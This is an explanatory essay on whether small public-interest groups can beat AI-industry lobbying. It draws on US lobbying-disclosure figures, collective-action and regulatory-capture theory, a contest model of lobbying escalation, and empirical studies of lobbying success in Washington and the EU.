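# Can modestly funded public-interest advocates prevail against industry lobbying on AI rules?

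## The two sides and what winning would mean

Companies, trade associations, unions, universities and charities all lobby, which means they try to change what legislators and officials decide. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. In 2022 there were 1,332. The rules they lobby on cover what AI developers must test or report before they release a model and who pays when a model does harm. They also cover whether states may legislate on AI at all or whether a federal rule will override state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

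Most of the people lobbying on AI work for businesses. The other side consists of public-interest advocates, groups that press for a policy without a direct commercial stake in it. Political scientists often call them citizen groups and have argued for decades over whether they can beat opponents with far more money.

### How lobbying works, and how much of it is public

Inside lobbying is direct contact with legislators, officials and their staff. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, lobbyists for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, as Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Outside lobbying works through the press, the public, petitions or advertising. Build American AI, an industry-backed group, planned a multimillion-dollar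 advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

US law makes part of this public. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, anyone who lobbies the federal government above certain thresholds must file quarterly reports with Congress. An organisation with its own lobbyists reports what it spent, and an outside lobbying firm reports what each client paid it. The filer picks a broad category from a fixed list, such as taxes or defence, and describes the specific topics in a free-text field. AI has no category of its own, so researchers find AI lobbying by searching the free text for keywords. The result may be just one figure. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a Washington nonprofit that works on AI policy, reported $230,000 of expenses for one quarter in a filing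 that October.

These reports leave out a lot. Filers don't have to break down the total by issue, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* points out, so a company's figure combines AI with the other issues it lobbies on. They also don't have to state whether they supported or opposed a bill. Advice that falls outside the legal definition of lobbying goes unreported: the defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its AI message, but the firm has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees are not disclosed. Tanglis and O'Grady also cite a former chairman of the federal energy regulator whose consulting firm represents data-centre companies in the stakeholder meetings of a regional electricity market. Lobbying of state legislatures falls under each state's own rules.

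Even the published totals differ by source. The watchdog group POGO, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 23%, which implies about $6.1 million for the second. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives second-quarter figures for the same companies that add up to $4.42 million. The gap may be due to how each source treats fees paid to outside lobbying firms, which a company's own report should already include.

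Election money goes through other channels. A super PAC is a US committee that reports to the Federal Election Commission and may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The industry's main one, Leading the Future, held $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Spending by advocacy nonprofits is harder to trace. If a nonprofit runs advertisements about a candidate's record on AI but avoids phrases such as "vote for", it reports only a yearly total to the tax authority and never has to name its donors, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.

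### Who is on each side

In research on lobbying, a side is everyone in and out of government who seeks the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they coordinate. The core of the industry side is the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chip makers such as Nvidia also have an obvious interest, as do investors, most visibly the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Trade groups represent many companies. One of them, the US Chamber of Commerce, had 91 lobbyists working at least partly on AI in 2025, more than any other client in Tanglis and O'Grady's data. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, and Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, 51.

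Because one lobbyist often serves several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each lobbyist-client pair. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of these pairs, or 82%. Unions, universities and advocacy organisations made up the other 1,094, only some of which involved groups that want stricter rules.

The advocates come from several causes. Some work mainly on the safety of advanced AI:

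- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organisation concerned with AI-related threats to national security;
- Americans for Responsible Innovation;
- Encode, which lives on individual donors and philanthropic foundations;
- the Secure AI Project, which has hired lobbyists in Nebraska alongside Encode and does not disclose its donors, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

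Other groups took up AI as part of older missions. Public Citizen works for consumers, Common Sense Media for children and the AFL-CIO for organised labour. Their goals overlap but are not the same. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), a coalition of advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats in April 2026, urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support. The coalition cited rising costs, harm to children, lost jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies.

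Who is on each side depends on the issue. On copyright, the Recording Industry Association of America opposes AI developers, and Bloomberg Government found that the association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Anthropic is harder to place because it lobbies for some safety rules that other developers resist. By September 2026 it had given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has three super PACs attached to it. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers suspect the company of wanting rules that would hold back its competitors. Whatever its motive, a company with a product to sell is not a public-interest advocate. If the two win on the same side, their victory is little evidence of what the advocate could have done alone.

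### The money on each side

The latest full-year figures for company lobbying are for 2025. Most come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics. Anthropic's figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The figures for the two advocacy groups are their total expenses in 2024, from tax returns compiled by the website Siviq.

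| Organisation | Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | $26.29m | Federal lobbying, all issues | Issue One |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2025 | $16.62m | Federal lobbying, all issues | Issue One |
| Microsoft | 2025 | $10.1m | Federal lobbying, all issues | Issue One |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $4.95m | Federal lobbying, all issues | Issue One |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $3.1m | Federal lobbying, all issues | Bloomberg Government |
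| OpenAI | 2025 | $2.99m | Federal lobbying, all issues | Issue One |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2024 | $2.59m | Everything the group spent | Siviq |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | $2.39m | Everything the group spent | Siviq |

The six companies together spent about $64 million on lobbying, roughly thirteen times the two groups' entire budgets. They also employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The spending ratio is rough. Meta's lobbyists spend much of their time on matters other than AI, which inflates the company side. The advocates' totals include rent, research and salaries for people who never meet a legislator, so their lobbying budgets are smaller than the figures in the table. The advocates' figures are also old. Americans for Responsible Innovation took in $5.2 million in 2024, up from $502,000 the year before,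 according to Lucidodata's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*, a profile drawn from its tax filings. At that pace, the group has probably outgrown its 2024 budget.

On lobbying alone, though, Americans for Responsible Innovation reported spending $230,000 in a single quarter of 2024, more than Anthropic's quarterly average that year. Anthropic's 2025 total was more than 330% above its 2024 total, which puts the 2024 average below $180,000 a quarter. The frontier developers have since come to spend much more, with Anthropic spending $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, by Stan's figures. Meta was far ahead throughout and still is. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

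A modestly funded group here is one that spends less than about $5 million a year on all its work. Both groups in the table met that description in 2024. Public First Action does not, having raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, as Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The safety side is no longer uniformly poor, though many of its organisations are. Lobbying budgets also leave out election money on both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI developers, executives and investors, including Anthropic's, to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups at over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms.

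### Five tests of winning

Suppose a group wants a state law requiring frontier developers to let outside experts test each new model before release. The group could claim victory at five different points.

1. Blocking an unwanted rule. A rival bill would forbid the state to impose any testing duty, and it fails.
2. Getting a rule adopted. The legislature passes a testing law and the governor signs it.
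3. Getting it at the strength sought. The final text still demands outside testers, and amendments have not reduced the duty to a report that the company writes about itself.
4. Seeing it enforced. An agency has the staff and the will to check, and a developer that skips the test pays for it.
5. Keeping it. The law survives repeal, lawsuits and federal preemption.

A group can meet one test of winning and fail another. If a law passes without its main duty, the group has won on adoption but lost on strength, and the weak law may make a stronger one harder to get because legislators feel they have dealt with the subject. Blocking a measure can also be an incomplete win. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to get a provision through Congress that would have barred states from regulating AI. That December President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim, which set up a task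 force to challenge state AI laws in court. Opponents of preemption had won in Congress but faced the fight again within the same year in another venue, meaning the body that decides an issue.

News coverage tends to stop once a rule is adopted. Whether the rule is enforced and whether it lasts matter more to the people it is meant to protect, and both can take years to become clear.

### Getting the outcome and causing it

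Each of the five tests measures preference attainment, that is, how close the final policy is to what a group wanted, whether or not the group had anything to do with it. Influence is the difference the group made compared with what would have happened without it. Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal-protection campaigns, splits the observed success rate of lobbying into two parts along the same line:

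success rate with lobbying = baseline success rate + effect of the lobbying

The baseline is how often the outcome would come about with no lobbying by the group. The second term is its influence.

A trade association that opposes a federal AI bill can get the result it wants while having little effect on it. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, and most bills in any Congress die without a vote. Suppose 95 of every 100 such bills would fail without the association's lobbying, and 97 fail with it. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic.) If the bill fails, the association can tell its members that it wins 97% of the time, but its lobbying raised the chance of failure by only two percentage points.

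A small charity that raised a similar bill's chance of passing from 5% to 15% would still lose 85 times in 100. Its influence would be ten percentage points, five times the association's, but a ranking by wins and losses would place it far below the association. Animal Ask makes the general point that lobbying for the status quo, the policy that stays in force if nothing is decided, can look very effective even when it changed nothing, because the status quo usually survives anyway.

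People who write about lobbying often assume that when an industry gets what it wants, its lobbying was the cause. Issue One added up $71 million of federal lobbying by eight technology companies in 2025 and concluded "That spending paid off," giving the December executive order as a leading example. The companies that wanted state laws out of the way did come closer to their goal. But the administration had been hostile to AI regulation from the start, and David Sacks, the adviser whom the order empowered, was himself a technology investor. The administration might have issued the same order if the companies had spent half as much. The order is equally consistent with the industry having had a large influence earlier, through donations and appointments, which the 2025 lobbying total would not measure.

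Measuring lobbying's influence requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Comparing groups that lobbied with groups that didn't is unreliable because groups tend to lobby when they expect to win. Opponents usually lobby at the same time, so two large efforts can cancel out and appear to have no effect. Some of the strongest influence leaves no trace, as when a legislator who expects a fight with the industry drafts a weaker bill, or none, before any lobbyist calls. Effects can also appear years after the lobbying. Lobbyists' own accounts are little help because they overestimate their success. Animal Ask's review of the academic literature found only one study that isolated the effect of lobbying from the baseline, and that study covered a single policy issue in a single setting.

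The best evidence of influence in a single contest is usually a dated record, such as drafts from before and after a meeting, a switched vote, or a sponsor's explanation of what changed their mind. This evidence is much weaker than an experiment, and it makes groups look more influential if they keep good records and publicize their victories. Small advocacy groups that depend on donors have good reason to do both.

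## Why a small industry can out-organise a large public

Intuit and H&R Block, the big American tax-preparation companies, served more than 60 million taxpayers between them in 2022, according to Fortune (2023). Both would lose customers if the government offered a free way to file online, yet they defend their business cheaply. Intuit spent $3.8 million on lobbying in 2025, by the figures in The Nation (2026). H&R Block spent just over $3 million in 2023, as reported in More Perfect Union's *TurboTax's Intuit Spent Record Amount Fighting IRS Direct File—and Failed*. Sums this small have inspired a hopeful argument:

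1. Even companies with a great deal at stake spend only a few million dollars a year on lobbying.
2. Extra lobbying money has falling returns, so the first dollars spent against the companies should do more than the companies' own last dollars.
3. The reform is popular with voters of both parties, which makes it easier to argue for.
4. Hardly anyone campaigns for it full time.

So one rich donor and a few capable policy staff might be enough to win. By the same reasoning, a group with $3 million could take on OpenAI, which spent about that much on federal lobbying in 2025.

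The argument holds only if the companies' budgets stay roughly the same once somebody challenges the companies. It also doesn't explain why nobody has already campaigned for a reform that is popular and whose opponents spend so little.

### Free riding

The economist Mancur Olson gave what became the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a hypothetical reform would save 40 million taxpayers $10 each and cost one company the full $400 million. A taxpayer who gives $10 to a $4 million campaign for the reform spends their whole gain to make the campaign 1/400,000 larger. If the reform passes, they save the $10 whether they gave or not. A self-interested taxpayer therefore gives nothing, which economists call free riding, even if all 40 million agree that the reform is good. The company can pay for a $4 million campaign by itself with 1% of what it stands to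 lose.

Olson argued that large groups can still organise when somebody can compel members to pay, as unions did through compulsory membership, or when the organisation offers members something they can't easily get elsewhere. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its medical journals and its help in malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of those services.

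Industries can often do without such devices because they contain few firms. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of all trade associations, a few members paid nearly half the costs. A firm with a large enough stake will pay for lobbying even though its competitors benefit for free.

Business as a whole has no such advantage, because thousands of companies with a mild interest in the same law free ride on each other much as consumers do. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half its money, and Olson noted that the association had failed to stop measures it opposed. By the same logic, a few frontier developers should be strong opponents of a testing rule aimed at them, but weaker when they need the rest of business to pay its share.

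Olson also wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations, and philanthropy pays for much of the advocacy on AI safety. A foundation concerned about AI can fund a campaign alone, as a company can, without collecting $10 from each of 40 million people. But it can't supply the 40 million people, whose votes would give a legislator a reason to listen, so a well-funded campaign may still have hardly any members.

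### What an organised industry asks for

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) addresses why elected officials give organised industries what they want. Learning about a policy takes time, and most policies affect any one voter very little. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries will have all ten working to elect somebody else, while the voters whom the refusals protected mostly won't have noticed. Industries also have the votes and resources, such as campaign money, that a political party needs. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Others call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

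An industry can ask the state for subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. Stigler thought limits on competitors were usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, had let in no new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's best evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but at 14,000 pounds for those that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers, another organised interest, owned many lorries, and where railways mostly carried goods too far for lorries to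 compete. His evidence on occupational licensing was much weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to obtain licensing earlier, but over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of its argument, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. He accepts that a rule can make people safer but notes that it may also favour big firms, which can more easily afford to comply. Established drug companies cope with safety and effectiveness trials far better than small innovators do, and many small banks closed under the burden of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms.

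The same could happen with AI. If a testing duty cost $5 million for each new model, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might give up. The largest developers may therefore resist a rule less than you would expect from its cost, or try to shape it instead of blocking it.

### Where AI safety rules fit

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided and sent students into regulatory agencies in the late 1970s to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The resulting 1980 book sorts policies by whether their benefits and costs are concentrated (large stakes for a few) or diffuse (small stakes for many). The examples below come from a 2001 Stanford GSB teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

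| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: river and harbour projects | Majoritarian politics: increases in welfare |

Stigler's theory describes client politics well, because the few who gain are organised and the many who pay are not. A duty to test frontier models before release looks like entrepreneurial politics, because it would lower the chance of a serious accident for everyone, while a few companies would bear most of the cost.

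Public-interest advocates are in a bad position because supporters of a policy usually lose when only its opponents are organised, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a textbook on political analysis. The exceptions tend to occur when somebody organises the beneficiaries, which is why this kind of politics is called "entrepreneurial". Representative Henry Waxman helped people with rare diseases to organise, and Congress then passed subsidies for drugs that companies had considered unprofitable. The tax reform of 1986 closed dozens of loopholes at once and used lower tax rates to win over the people who would benefit. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue, in a book that Prospect discusses, that scandals can also give advocates a temporary opening. The textbook advises opponents in that situation to call for more study until the public loses interest.

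People disagree about whether AI rules belong in this cell. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has warned that special interests could distort AI regulation, the Alexander Hamilton Institute reports. He means public employees and professions whose work AI will change. If lawyers or teachers obtained a rule that kept AI out of their jobs, they would be the few who gain, and their clients and pupils would lose out. That would be client politics, with the professions as the client. Peltzman's point about compliance costs also leads to client politics, but with the largest AI developers as the client. Copyright belongs under interest-group politics, because record companies and AI developers are both organised.

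Developers could dispute this classification for their own reason, arguing that a safety rule would raise prices or delay useful products for everyone, which would make its costs diffuse. If no company made money from the hazard, regulating AI risk might resemble defending against asteroids, which the textbook classes as majoritarian politics because nobody is well organised for or against it.

A deeper objection to Wilson's distinction is that a law's costs and benefits aren't fixed in advance. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops the distinction for this reason and sorts issues by which side is organised. Politics decides who bears the costs, often while the law is being drafted. A testing duty that applies only to the most expensive models gives thousands of smaller companies little reason to object, but the remaining opponents have more at stake and can coordinate more easily. A wider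 duty would spread the cost and create more opponents, most with less to lose.

For a narrow testing duty, the entrepreneurial label still seems right to me in substance.

The companies that would pay for the tests already employ dozens of lobbyists, while most of the people the tests would protect have never heard of the proposal. Rules on copyright or professional licensing need a different analysis.

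### How weak interests win anyway

Diffuse interests do better in practice than Olson and Stigler would predict. In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) studied consumer, retail, credit, drug and farm policy in several countries and found that they often won. He argues that their main difficulty is legitimacy, meaning that they have to convince legislators that their aims serve the public better than the industry's do. They overcome it through "legitimacy coalitions", in which activists, regulators and some part of industry unite around a story about the public good, such as protection from harm. His cases include drug policy in the United States and farm policy in Europe.

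P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day* relays several reasons the writer Jonathan Rauch drew from the book for why weak groups can succeed. People trust weak groups more because these groups seem less self-interested. Conviction as well as money motivates activists. Politicians sometimes take up a cause before its beneficiaries have organised, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he started federal pensions before retired people saw themselves as a political group. A weak group can also join a strong one, as consumers do when they side with exporters against tariffs.

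A reviewer in *Political Science Quarterly* agrees that diffuse interests win more often than a crude capture model predicts, but objects that Trumbull misreads Olson and lumps him with Stigler. Olson knew that large groups form and wanted to explain how. On that reading, Olson's and Trumbull's books are fairly compatible, since conviction and alliances can make up for a missing financial incentive.

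Trumbull's cases show that weak interests can win, but not how often, because the cases were chosen rather than sampled from all contests. The coalitions also include industry allies, so it is unclear who deserves the credit. Anthropic's financial support for AI safety groups raises the same doubt, and it also gives opponents a way to attack the trust that small groups would otherwise enjoy.

### A model of escalation

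How hard would an industry fight back if a small group challenged it? Economists study such questions with contest models, in which rivals spend money they can't recover for a chance at a prize. In the simplest form of a model from the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance equals its share of the total spending. If the advocates spend x and the industry spends y, then

advocates' chance = x / (x + y)

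Suppose the industry has V at stake and sees x before it chooses y. Its expected benefit, after paying for the lobbying, is

V × y / (x + y) − y

One more dollar of lobbying raises the first term by V × x / (x + y)². The industry keeps spending until that gain has fallen to one dollar, which happens when (x + y)² = xV. Its best reply is therefore

y = √(xV) − x

and the advocates' chance becomes √(x/V). With V at $400 million and x at $1 million, the square root of 400 is 20, so total spending is $20 million. The industry pays $19 million of it, and the advocates have a 5% chance.

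| Advocates spend | Industry's best reply | Advocates' chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | $19m | 5% |
| $4m | $36m | 10% |
| $25m | $75m | 25% |
| $100m | $100m | 50% |

The advocates must quadruple their budget to double their chance of winning. If they spend $4 million, their chance is only 10%, because the industry spends more in response. It would be 36% if the industry kept its spending at $7 million.

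Low industry spending today can simply mean that there is no serious challenger. With $400 million at stake, $7 million is the industry's best response to opponents who spend only about $130,000. Diminishing returns don't support the hopeful argument either. If advocates spend $1 million against the industry's $7 million, the industry's next dollar still protects $6.25 of its expected stake, and it has reason to keep spending more until it reaches $19 million.

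Popularity helps more. Suppose public support is worth as much to the advocates as h dollars of spending. Their chance becomes (x + h) / (x + h + y), and the industry's best reply is √((x + h)V) − (x + h). With $1 million of spending and support worth $15 million, the calculation is:

- x + h = $16 million
- total on both sides = √(16 × 400) = $80 million
- industry spending = 80 − 16 = $64 million
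- advocates' chance = 16/80 = 20%

The industry now spends more than three times as much as before, and the advocates are still four times as likely to win. Taken literally, though, the formula gives them a 19.4% chance even if they spend nothing, because nearly all of their strength in it comes from public support. It also implies that the industry should have been spending $62 million before the advocates arrived. More plausibly, public support counts for little until somebody turns it into letters, hearings and votes. If so, the first $1 million could greatly improve the advocates' chances, because it mobilises public support that the formula counts as another $15 million.

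Economists call a term like h a head start. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that such terms have been criticised as ad hoc and derives them from more basic assumptions. But Yu's proof requires at least three contestants, so it doesn't show that those assumptions lead only to this formula when there are two sides.

The model also represents the industry as one decision-maker. If four equal firms shared the $400 million stake and each considered only its own $100 million, together they would spend only $9 million in response to the advocates' $1 million, and the advocates' chance would double to 10%. The free riding Olson described therefore helps the advocates, at least until a trade association gets the firms to pay jointly.

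In the tax fight, the companies increased their lobbying spending much less than the model predicts. Intuit spent a record amount against Direct File, the government's free filing service, but H&R Block's lobbying spending rose only from nearly $2.7 million in 2022 to just over $3 million in 2023. The companies may have expected to lose less than $400 million, or more lobbying money may stop helping long before spending reaches $19 million.

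An industry may also have power that doesn't appear as spending. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, note that the American sugar industry gained over $1 billion from federal protection in 1998, while its political committees gave $2.8 million over two years. In their model, a group gives a candidate $2,000 and threatens to give the opponent $10,000 if the candidate refuses to help. The candidate responds as if to a gift of $12,000, but the records show only $2,000. House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit the model's predictions about who gives to whom, though nobody can observe the threats themselves. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) have a simpler explanation for small contributions: donors give mainly to take part in politics, not to buy policy. If so, industry contributions influence policy less than they appear to, and advocates' own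 donations would probably achieve little too.

Even a 5% chance of success can be worth paying for. If the reform would save taxpayers $400 million, a $1 million attempt has an expected benefit of $20 million. The odds get worse as the industry grows. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes AI regulation as a race, because policymakers need time to learn which rules are right and the industry gains political power in the meantime. If the stake in the model rises from $400 million to $1.6 billion, a $1 million attempt's chance of success falls from 5% to 2.5%.

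## Does the better-funded side win?

In the contest model, the side that spends more has the better chance by assumption. Famous cases are a poor test of that assumption because journalists mostly cover lobbying campaigns that were expensive, scandalous or successful. They rarely report on a company that spends heavily on an obscure bill and gets nothing.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, dealt with this problem by randomly sampling organisations from the federal lobbying register, giving the more active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation which issue they had worked on most recently. The issue didn't have to involve a bill, and nobody else had to be working on it. This produced 98 issues, including trade with China, the rules on who may join a credit union, and Medicare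 payments for cervical screening. The team then held more than 300 interviews with participants on every side and followed each issue for four years around the turn of the century.

The researchers identified 214 sides across 98 issues. For each side, they added up the participants' lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, members, assets and lobbyists who had recently worked in government. After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. These resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

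In *Does Money Buy Power?*, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) made a simpler comparison with the same data. For each issue, they checked which side had more of a given resource and whether that side got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Finances of associations | 64 | 55% |
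| Finances of businesses | 37 | 48% |
| Lobbyists recently in government | 40 | 55% |

Leech and colleagues argued that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. Their data rule out 80%, but 64 issues are too few to rule out 60%. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time. Chance alone could move that figure by about 12 percentage points either way, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 40% and 64%.

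The team did find that money had an effect when it compared opponents' resources and allowed for other factors, such as the White House's position. A side seeking change had a 17% chance of getting at least some of it within two years if its resources, relative to its opponents', were at the 20th percentile, and a 32% chance if they were at the 80th. For sides defending the status quo, the same increase in relative resources raised the chance of success from 76% to 94%. After four years the effect was weaker for defenders and no longer measurable for challengers. The White House's position mattered more than money. When the White House wanted a change, defenders' chance of preserving the status quo for two years fell from 88% to 29%.

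Money can nearly double a side's chances and still explain under 5% of the outcomes, because opposing sides rarely differ much in resources. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large gap. On 12 of those, the richer side wanted change, and policy changed on 5 of them, about the same rate as across all 98. On the other 7, the richer side defended the status quo, which survived on 6.

On the 16 issues most relevant to public-interest advocates, business stood alone against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. Business won nine and the coalitions won seven. Unions did worse, losing nine of their eleven fights with business, even though the average union gave $4.4 million to campaigns over two election cycles, compared with $187,000 for the average citizen group. Members of the team, writing in Good Authority about a later analysis of these contests, warned that reforms aimed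 mainly at money are unlikely to correct any imbalance in favour of business.

### Why money looks weak in these data

In the half-year that Leech and colleagues measured, the average company spent about $1 million on lobbying and the average citizen group $177,000. But rich and poor groups often wanted the same thing. Drug companies and AIDS activists, some of the richest and poorest groups in Washington, usually fight over prices, yet they lobbied together for extra federal money to buy AIDS drugs for people without adequate insurance. Each company put in $5,000 and each activist group $500, and they got the extra money.

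Groups with large and small lobbying budgets often took the same side. The correlation between a group's own lobbying spending and that of its allies was only 0.16, where 1 would mean that the biggest spenders always sided with each other. Since everyone on a side gets the same outcome, a single group's wealth can't predict success very well. The finding is less encouraging for small groups than it first appears, because a citizen group that wins alongside drug companies hasn't beaten an industry.

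A well-resourced push for change also usually brought out well-resourced opposition, as the contest model predicts. Some sides had advantages that money couldn't match. The banks, one of the richest lobbies in Washington, kept losing to the credit unions, which had a sympathetic regulator and a small-town image. One bank lobbyist complained that nobody wants to tax "mom and pop".

Earlier victories are harder to see because the policy in force when a study begins already reflects past fights, including any that money won. For example, under the student-loan system of the time, banks made the loans and the federal government guaranteed repayment. The banks earned fees at no risk, and students paid more than they would have for a government loan. If the banks then lobbied for something extra and failed, a study would record a defeat for a rich lobby, even though the banks kept a very profitable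 arrangement. Wealthy interests may also stop an issue from being raised at all, and then no lobbyist will name it in an interview.

Four years may also be too short a period. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that a longer study might have found that more than half of the campaigns succeeded. The campaign to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills supports this. Phone companies and nearly 100 allied groups backed it, nobody organised against them, and the House passed their bill with only two votes against. The bill stalled in the Senate, and the budget surplus that would have paid for it disappeared. Six years later, after the study had ended, court rulings stopped the tax on long-distance calls.

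In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have revisited the same 98 issues to see whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. An advantage that builds slowly could show over 20 years even if nobody could detect it over four.

### Reputation follows money more closely than results do

McKay (2013), in *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy*, reached a similar result from a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists, who described more than 3,000 efforts on 77 issues. McKay measured success by the lobbyist's own assessment, by the average assessment of everyone on the same side, and by whether the proposal became law. The employer's income, membership and campaign contributions did not predict success on any measure. Sending more lobbyists didn't help either. Business lobbyists reported more success than public-interest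 lobbyists but were no more likely to get the outcome they wanted.

Lobbyists who contacted Congress and federal agencies and worked in more venues did better, and those with richer employers were more likely to do this. Money may therefore help indirectly, by paying for somebody to follow an issue from Congress to an agency and then to court. McKay doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect. Lobbyists for hire were less often on the winning side, probably because clients hire them for difficult cases. If groups spend most when they expect to lose, spending will look less useful than it is.

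An organisation's total income is also a crude measure, since a large company may spend almost nothing on politics. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, asked organisations involved in Swiss energy policy for their political budgets specifically. They invited 680 to take part and obtained usable answers from 312. They then compared three measures of influence:

- **The organisation's own view.** Each step up a seven-step budget scale went with a self-rating 0.23 points higher on a six-point scale.
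- **Its reputation.** Other organisations named the bigger spenders as influential more often.
- **Preference attainment.** Across 44 questions in two energy bills, the bigger spenders were slightly less likely to get what they had asked for, by about one percentage point per step.

Preference attainment doesn't measure influence, and large groups may ask for more ambitious changes, so the last result doesn't mean that money is harmful. But it does cast doubt on lists of powerful lobbies. Baumgartner's team found no relation between a side's success and the number of its members in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the 25 most powerful lobbying groups.

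### When business loses in the European Union

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found that business did markedly worse than citizen groups. They studied 70 laws that the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials identified 112 disputed points and 1,043 participants from outside government. For each point, they placed every participant's ideal policy on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and what would have happened without a new law. Success was then

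success = (distance from ideal to no-law result) − (distance from ideal to outcome)

In a dispute over tyre noise, for example, manufacturers opposed tighter limits. Without a new law, limits would not have tightened, so the manufacturers' position and the no-law result were both at 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100, and the outcome was at 75. The manufacturers' score was 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups' score was 100 − 25 = 75.

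Across all the disputed points, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of businesses gained and 44% lost. The difference disappeared when interest groups disagreed little with each other, or when the European Parliament was consulted but did not share the power to decide.

The study's starting point favours citizen groups. It leaves out any proposal that business had already persuaded the Commission to drop, and the Commission mostly proposes regulation that it expects to pass. Congress has no equivalent body, and most of its bills fail. More than a third of the businesses also wanted exactly the outcome that would follow if no law passed, so the best score they could get was zero. The main finding still held when Dür and colleagues excluded such participants.

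The study by Dür and colleagues compares business with citizen groups, not rich groups with poor ones. Where the study had staff numbers, the citizen groups employed more people than the business associations did, and staff size did not predict success. The citizen groups' advantage was an ally that wrote the first draft.

### Do the affluent get their way?

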